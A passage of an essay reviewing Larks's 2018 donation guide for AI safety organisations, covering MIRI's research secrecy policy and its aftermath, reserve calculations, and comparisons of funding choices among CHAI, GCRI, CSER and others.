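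Open Philanthropy gave again in February 2019, three months after MIRI announced the policy. An addition that November brought the grant to $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) explains that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and that the pros and cons looked much the same as before. It does not mention the private research. Small donors could see that a large donor was still funding MIRI, but not whether anybody had checked the research it was funding.

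Finally, Larks wondered whether MIRI's employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping quiet about infohazards. Such leaks might expose fraud, but they probably wouldn't reveal that research was merely going badly, because employees who believe in the research have nothing to leak and those who have lost faith can leave without saying why.

### What MIRI published in 2018

Larks wrote that, because of the policy, MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018 apart from the exceptions he reviewed. The announcement came too late in the year to explain this by itself, although Soares mentioned there that he was no longer spending much time writing papers.

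The most substantial exception was *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski about the problems behind agent foundations. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete picture of the world. It also has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. Larks found the series very intuitive, but said little of it would be new to someone who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers.

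Larks also reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky's exchange with Paul Christiano about amplification, and Demski's illustrated explanation of some results about logical induction. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky defended MIRI's indirect approach by imagining people who try to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Larks enjoyed it but was not sure it would convince outsiders. Elsewhere in the review, he praised a paper by Manheim and Garrabrant for clarifying the different ways a measure can become unreliable once people rely on it.

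Most of this was explanation or argument, so "essentially nothing" is a fair description of MIRI's new technical results. But it undervalues *Embedded Agency*. Larks had praised FHI's governance agenda for making a subject easier to enter, and this series did the same for agent foundations. A commenter on the 2019 edition said the series was the first thing that made him feel he understood what MIRI's technical research was about. The individual papers had mostly confused him.

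In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) described its recent public results as small compared with two forthcoming papers. One, *Risks from Learned Optimization* by Evan Hubinger and others, came out in 2019 and became a standard reference on how a trained system could end up pursuing a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. The other was Soares's solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an AI system could trust the successors it builds. Soares had still not published it when Larks wrote his 2019 edition, and outsiders could not tell whether he was withholding it, had no time to finish it or had found a mistake.

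### The replies in 2019

Larks repeated his argument in the 2019 edition, and added that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work. A commenter whose research MIRI funded agreed that it was fair to judge an organisation only by its public output, but did not see why a secrecy policy should disqualify it. Donors could treat the private research like management overheads, as a cost worth paying if the public work is good enough. But the cost was large. MIRI later said that the private programme it began in 2017 had been its largest focus for several years.

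The commenter who had learned a lot from *Embedded Agency* said he had never relied on outside experts to check MIRI's work. He supported donating to MIRI because he trusted the way its leaders thought and because they had recognised early that AI was an existential risk. He also doubted that secrecy had removed much scrutiny. Academia and industry had mostly ignored MIRI when it was open, and the few outsiders who engaged with its work, such as Christiano, tended to say they did not see why it would succeed.

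Someone replied that Open Philanthropy had evaluated the logical induction paper and made MIRI a large grant because of it. The commenter agreed and said that for reasons like this he would like MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years. He was conceding a good deal to Larks. Outside evaluation had been rare, but it had helped MIRI get $3.75 million, and it had depended on a published result.

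The same commenter valued MIRI's annual reports. He feared that without them he might learn after five years that MIRI's leaders had long thought the research was doomed. In the latest report, MIRI had admitted that progress in 2019 was slower than expected, which he took as a sign of honesty. Larks gave the admission little weight because he thought differences in how well organisations claim to be doing mostly reflect their optimism or salesmanship.

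### What happened to the private research

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Progress had been too slow, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or moved on to different experiments.

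Larks had offered several explanations for MIRI's silence, and failure looks closest to what happened, though the project was only about a year old in 2018 and may not have been failing yet. The announcement also counts against the less innocent explanations, because Soares and Yudkowsky gave up their own project and said so publicly. But Turner's worry about duplicated work also applies to failed research, and the update described MIRI's research only in general terms, so other researchers could learn little about which ideas to avoid.

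Soares predicted in 2018 that the policy would speed up MIRI's research considerably, but slow progress later became one of his reasons for giving up. This is poor evidence for or against secrecy, since nobody knows how fast the same people would have worked in the open. Most of MIRI's other research also remained nondisclosed by default, though in 2020 its researchers and associates published Hubinger's overview of 11 alignment proposals and two new mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents.

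MIRI does not seem to have been short of money. It had set two targets for its fundraiser at the end of 2018. Together with the $4.3 million it had already raised that year, the first target, $500,000, would cover its central estimate of spending in 2019, and the second, $1.2 million, would cover the top of its range. According to MIRI (2018), 345 donors gave $946,981, which met the first target but not the second. Larks did not give to MIRI that year. For the fundraiser a year later, MIRI's *February 2020 newsletter* (2020) reported $601,120 from more than 250 donors, including matching funds. Soares had led donors to expect a drop, but we cannot tell from two totals whether secrecy caused it.

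Large funders more than made up for this. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. It held no formal fundraiser that winter and told donors it would make its case once its plans were firmer. Larks had suggested that a secretive organisation might decide it could do without small donors, and by then they provided less than a fifth of MIRI's income.

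MIRI (2024) wrote that it began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and started moving into communications and governance research in 2023. Its new focus was warning policymakers and the public about the danger from AI. In 2018, Soares had justified the secrecy policy partly by saying that MIRI was better suited to research than to outreach. In September 2025, he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

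## Budgets, reserves and where Larks gave his money

Larks didn't donate to MIRI in 2018 because of its secrecy and because it already had a large budget and large reserves. He compared the organisations' reserves by estimating how long each could operate on the money it had.

### How he measured reserves

Larks used this formula, which gives an answer in years:

reserves = (cash and grants) / (2019 budget − committed annual funding)

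Committed annual funding is money that somebody has promised to pay each year. Suppose a group has $1 million in cash, spends $1 million a year, and has a promise of $500,000 a year for the next two years. It needs only $500,000 a year from its cash, so it can last two years. Adding the promised $1 million to the cash and dividing by the whole budget also gives two years. Adding the promise to the cash and also subtracting it from the budget wrongly gives four. Larks did not explain how he avoided this error, and in the 2019 edition he divided by the whole budget.

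MIRI, CHAI and others had sent Larks more complicated calculations, but he wanted one he could apply to everybody. Some groups were much more open about their finances than others, and he warned that his estimates were "suggestive only".

The answer also depends heavily on which budget is used. AI Impacts had just over $400,000, which would last 1.1 years at the $360,000 it planned to spend in 2019, but 4.4 years at the $90,000 it spent in 2018. GCRI had about $280,000, which would last two years at its 2018 spending of $140,000, but less than seven months at its target of $500,000. Most of GCRI's money came from a single $250,000 donation, which arrived after some of the other groups had sent Larks their figures, and he wondered whether it was fair to count it.

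The table compares his figures with what the groups later spent, according to his 2019 edition. He did not give GCRI's reserves in years, so the table uses its target budget. FRI appears with its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF).

| Organisation | Planned 2019 budget | Estimated reserves | Later reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $4.8 million | 1.5 years | $6 million |
| CHAI | $3 million | 2 years | $2 million |
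| CSER | $1 million | 1.25 years | £801,000 (2018–19) |
| GCRI | $500,000 | 0.6 years | $250,000 |
| Ought | $1 million | 0.5 years | $1 million |
| AI Impacts | $360,000 | 1.1 years | $316,000 |
| EAF/FRI | $925,000 | 1.5 years | $1.125 million |

### How much is too much

Larks thought a year's reserves gave a charity plenty of time to raise more. He could see why charities wanted more than that, since a good one might close by accident if donors' mood changed. But he thought money in the bank could be paying for research now, at that charity or another, and that future donors could pay for future work. He also worried that a charity with large reserves no longer has to convince anybody of its value, and so might "go rogue".

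Larks also argued that a charity would shrink if it wanted longer reserves than its donors did. Suppose a charity spends $1 million a year, has $1 million in the bank and insists on having two years' money. It halves its spending to make the money last. Donors then decide that it needs only $500,000 in reserve, and the charity cuts its spending again. Larks expected this to continue until the charity's budget reached zero and the money had gone to groups that spent it sooner, which he thought was a good result. Few charities seem likely to behave like this, because most would rather accept a smaller reserve than shrink to nothing. The argument also doesn't account for the effect of short reserves on recruitment, since a good researcher may not want to join a group that could run out of money within a year.

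A commenter made the more practical objection that a charity that raises money once a year and keeps 12 months' reserves will be nearly bankrupt once a year. It could probably raise the money in time if it did nothing else, but a research group benefits from not having to worry about fundraising. With 18 months' reserves, it would still have six months to find a solution after a bad fundraiser.

Larks replied that charities raise money in two waves, one in December and one over the rest of the year, so a group that starts December with 12 months' money can fail to raise anything in either wave and still survive until the next December, when donors can rescue it. But he conceded that this was rather unfair, because he was leaving other December donors to give first and treating himself as the donor of last resort. He agreed that 18 months might be more reasonable, and used that figure from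 the 2019 edition onwards.

This concession weakens his second reason for passing over MIRI. MIRI had 18 months' reserves, exactly the amount he now accepted, and its budget left out a new office that it was thinking of buying. CHAI had two years' reserves, and he donated to it. If neither group had other income, CHAI's money would have lasted about three years at the rate it actually spent the following year, and MIRI's a little over one. Larks could not have known that in December 2018, but even on his own estimates, reserves cannot explain why he chose CHAI over MIRI, whereas MIRI's secrecy can.

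### Where he gave

Larks decided to give to CHAI and GCRI but did not say how much. Each group's budget, its reserves and the use it could make of a small donation help explain his choices.

Larks was impressed by the quality and volume of CHAI's research, and thought it had more room for funding than FHI. He did not say what it would do with extra money. CHAI spent a third less than planned in 2019, which suggests that a lack of money was not holding it back. Larks thanked CHAI for being more open about its finances than almost anyone else.

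Larks had donated to MIRI for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and that nobody else would do it, but in 2018 he felt he could not do so "in good faith". By not donating, he passed up an offer of matching money. He considered most schemes that match donations to one charity somewhat dishonest (though he had once funded one himself), but this one looked as though it would bring MIRI money it would not otherwise get.

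**FHI and GPI.** Larks rated FHI's research very highly and thought GPI had promising papers on the way. But Oxford's rules required GPI to have the money for a researcher's whole contract, usually four or five years, before it could hire anyone. He thought this made research at both institutes significantly more expensive to fund, though he admitted that hiring in the Bay Area was expensive too. A donor who pays for five years of research still gets five years of research, so the drawbacks are mainly the delay and being unable to move the money if the work goes badly. There were stronger reasons not to fund FHI: Open Philanthropy had just given it $13.4 million over three years, it seemed to be limited more by talent than by money, and it had not answered Larks' emails about donations.

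**Ought.** Larks was torn about Ought, which he called a very valuable project but thought needed money slightly less than some other groups did. This is hard to reconcile with his estimate that it had only six months' reserves. Ought had told him it would use more money for reserves, researchers and programmers, and that it could use more even if Open Philanthropy renewed its grant. He may have expected the renewal to cover most of the gap, but he did not say so. He disliked that Open Philanthropy sometimes paid only half of what a charity needed, because the charity then had to spend time finding other donors, and those donors had to do their own research.

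**AI Impacts**, like GCRI, was small and wanted to grow. GCRI planned to make its part-time researchers full-time, while AI Impacts would have to find new people, which Larks considered much riskier. He also thought, correctly, that it had enough money to try. It spent close to its planned budget in 2019 without a donation from him.

Larks thought **FRI** had enough money. He also worried more about "risky unilateral action" from FRI than from other groups, probably because of its past sympathy for negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. On a strict reading, this view can imply that human extinction would be good. Kaj Sotala, who worked at FRI, replied that his colleagues held a range of views, many of them much less extreme. He said they tried to cooperate with people who had other values and discouraged anyone who shared their concerns from doing anything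 stupid.

Larks did not think a small donor could make a real difference to DeepMind, OpenAI or the safety researchers at the Australian National University. He had no time to evaluate the Foresight Institute, which worked on AI and nanotechnology, and regretted this because a little money might matter a lot to such a small group. Two other groups, Median and Convergence, were too new to judge. He preferred not to give through the Future of Life Institute, which made grants to university researchers, because he wanted to choose the recipients himself.

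### GCRI against CSER

Larks compared GCRI with CSER because both studied many existential risks and mainly published on strategy. He said it was not clear that GCRI had produced less, even though CSER had spent about seven times as much.

A rough count supports him. Larks discussed nine publications under GCRI's heading and eight under CSER's, including a popular book by Martin Rees and a modification that added superintelligence to the computer game Civilization V. That is about $16,000 per publication for GCRI and $125,000 for CSER. If we add the fourteen that CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, said were missing, CSER's figure falls to about $45,000. The omission made CSER look nearly three times as expensive as it should have, but GCRI's cost per publication is still much lower.

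The number of publications doesn't measure their quality. Adam Gleave, who won a 2017 donor lottery and could allocate its money, gave some of it to GCRI but advised it to publish less and concentrate on quality. Larks found this advice plausible, and GCRI told him it had made changes. Only about a third of GCRI's nine publications were mainly about AI. Larks thought one of these was partisan and was confused by the method of another, and he admitted he could not really judge the work on nuclear war and asteroids.

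The comparison also put CSER at a disadvantage because of where Larks listed its AI research. He reviewed *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* under FHI, although CSER researchers helped write it. He put Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper with Stephen Cave on the dangers of describing AI development as a race under "Other Research", although it had apparently won a best paper award. CSER had also helped students set up a parliamentary group on future generations, as a paper in a collection it edited had recommended. Larks noted this, but it counted for little under his method.

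A new donor to GCRI would be paying for its expansion, so the low cost of its past work was only a partial guide to what new donations would achieve. Larks warned that small groups often become less productive as they grow, because their early success depends on the founder. This concern clearly applied to GCRI, since Seth Baum seemed to have done most of its work in 2018.

GCRI hardly had the chance to expand. It had hoped to raise $1.5 million for three years, but it seems to have raised roughly $280,000 in 2019, judging from its spending and its balance a year later. It took on a second full-time employee but published less, which it blamed partly on timing and partly on its new emphasis on quality. Larks's 2019 edition discusses three GCRI publications, at about $83,000 each, and eleven by CSER, at a little over $90,000 each. GCRI had lost most of the advantage that decided the comparison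 in 2018, though one bad year does not show that Larks was wrong then.

### Paying for work already done

Larks also planned to start donating to individual researchers for useful work they had already done. He thought it was inefficient that people were either fully employed by an organisation or not paid at all, and that donors had to pay in advance for work that might produce nothing useful. The researchers would not have to apply or promise anything, so only Larks would have extra work.

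Unlike an ordinary grant, a retrospective donation puts the risk of failure on the researcher rather than the donor. Suppose a project costs a researcher $10,000 in lost earnings and has a one in four chance of producing something useful. A donor who pays only for successes would have to pay $40,000 per success for the researcher to break even on average. The researcher would also need savings to live on in the meantime. And the prospect of a donation can only encourage people who expect to get one, which is hard to do if the donor hasn't said what he will pay for or how much.

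Larks compared his plan to impact certificates, which let people buy and sell the credit for good work. A researcher issues a certificate for a finished project, and anyone can buy it and later resell it. An investor could therefore fund a researcher early on in return for the certificate, and hope to sell it to a donor once the work has proved valuable. Because Larks's donations would be simple gifts, nobody would have to set up a market or decide who owns the credit, but investors would have no reason to support the researcher before the donation arrives.

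It is not clear whether he ever made such a donation. He did not mention the plan when he announced his decisions in the next three editions.

### The missing section on BERI

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supports existential risk researchers at universities, for instance by hiring assistants for them. Larks had shown BERI a draft, but it still asked him to remove its section. He agreed, calling this a professional courtesy, and left a note where the section had been. Readers can't tell what he had written or why BERI objected. The section was probably not very hostile, since he also withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate.

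Larks relied on the organisations for their budgets and would need their help again the next year. That made it hard for him to refuse, and an organisation with more to hide could have made the same request, though there is no sign that any did. When CSER disagreed with him, it posted its corrections in the comments, which was much more useful to donors because everyone could compare them with the original.

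BERI was back in the 2019 edition, and a year later Larks wrote that he would probably donate to it.

### What he did in later years

In 2019 Larks again refused to fund MIRI, in almost the same words. In 2020 he was more positive, saying that MIRI had good people and a good track record and that the little it released was strong. But he still could not endorse giving money to a large organisation that had gone years without producing tangible evidence. In 2021 he explained his decision without naming MIRI, saying only that some groups did not disclose enough for him to evaluate them.

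Larks supported CHAI for two more years. In 2019 he acknowledged that its large reserves made a donation less urgent, but said there were few other ways to fund technical safety research. In 2020 he planned a "significant donation", despite some concern that Rohin Shah was leaving. He gave to GCRI once more in 2019, in case its poor year was bad timing, and left it out of his decision in 2020. He also donated to Ought in 2019, after hesitating to do so the year before.

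Larks' biggest change was to let other people decide where his donations went. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes grants, many to individuals and small projects. In his 2017 edition Larks complained that it did not seem to be making grants, and in 2018 he doubted that its new managers would solve the problem. He first gave to it in 2019, because it could find small projects that he could not and many of the best large organisations no longer needed his money. He gave again in 2020.

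By 2021 the fund was the only place he planned to donate. He had asked the organisations he reviewed which other group they would most like to see funded, and the fund came far ahead of the rest, though some of the organisations may have hoped for grants from it. He thought its public reporting had been weak that year but was satisfied with the information it had given him privately. His readers could not see that information, so they had to rely on his word, much as MIRI's small donors would have had to rely on a large donor who had read its private research.
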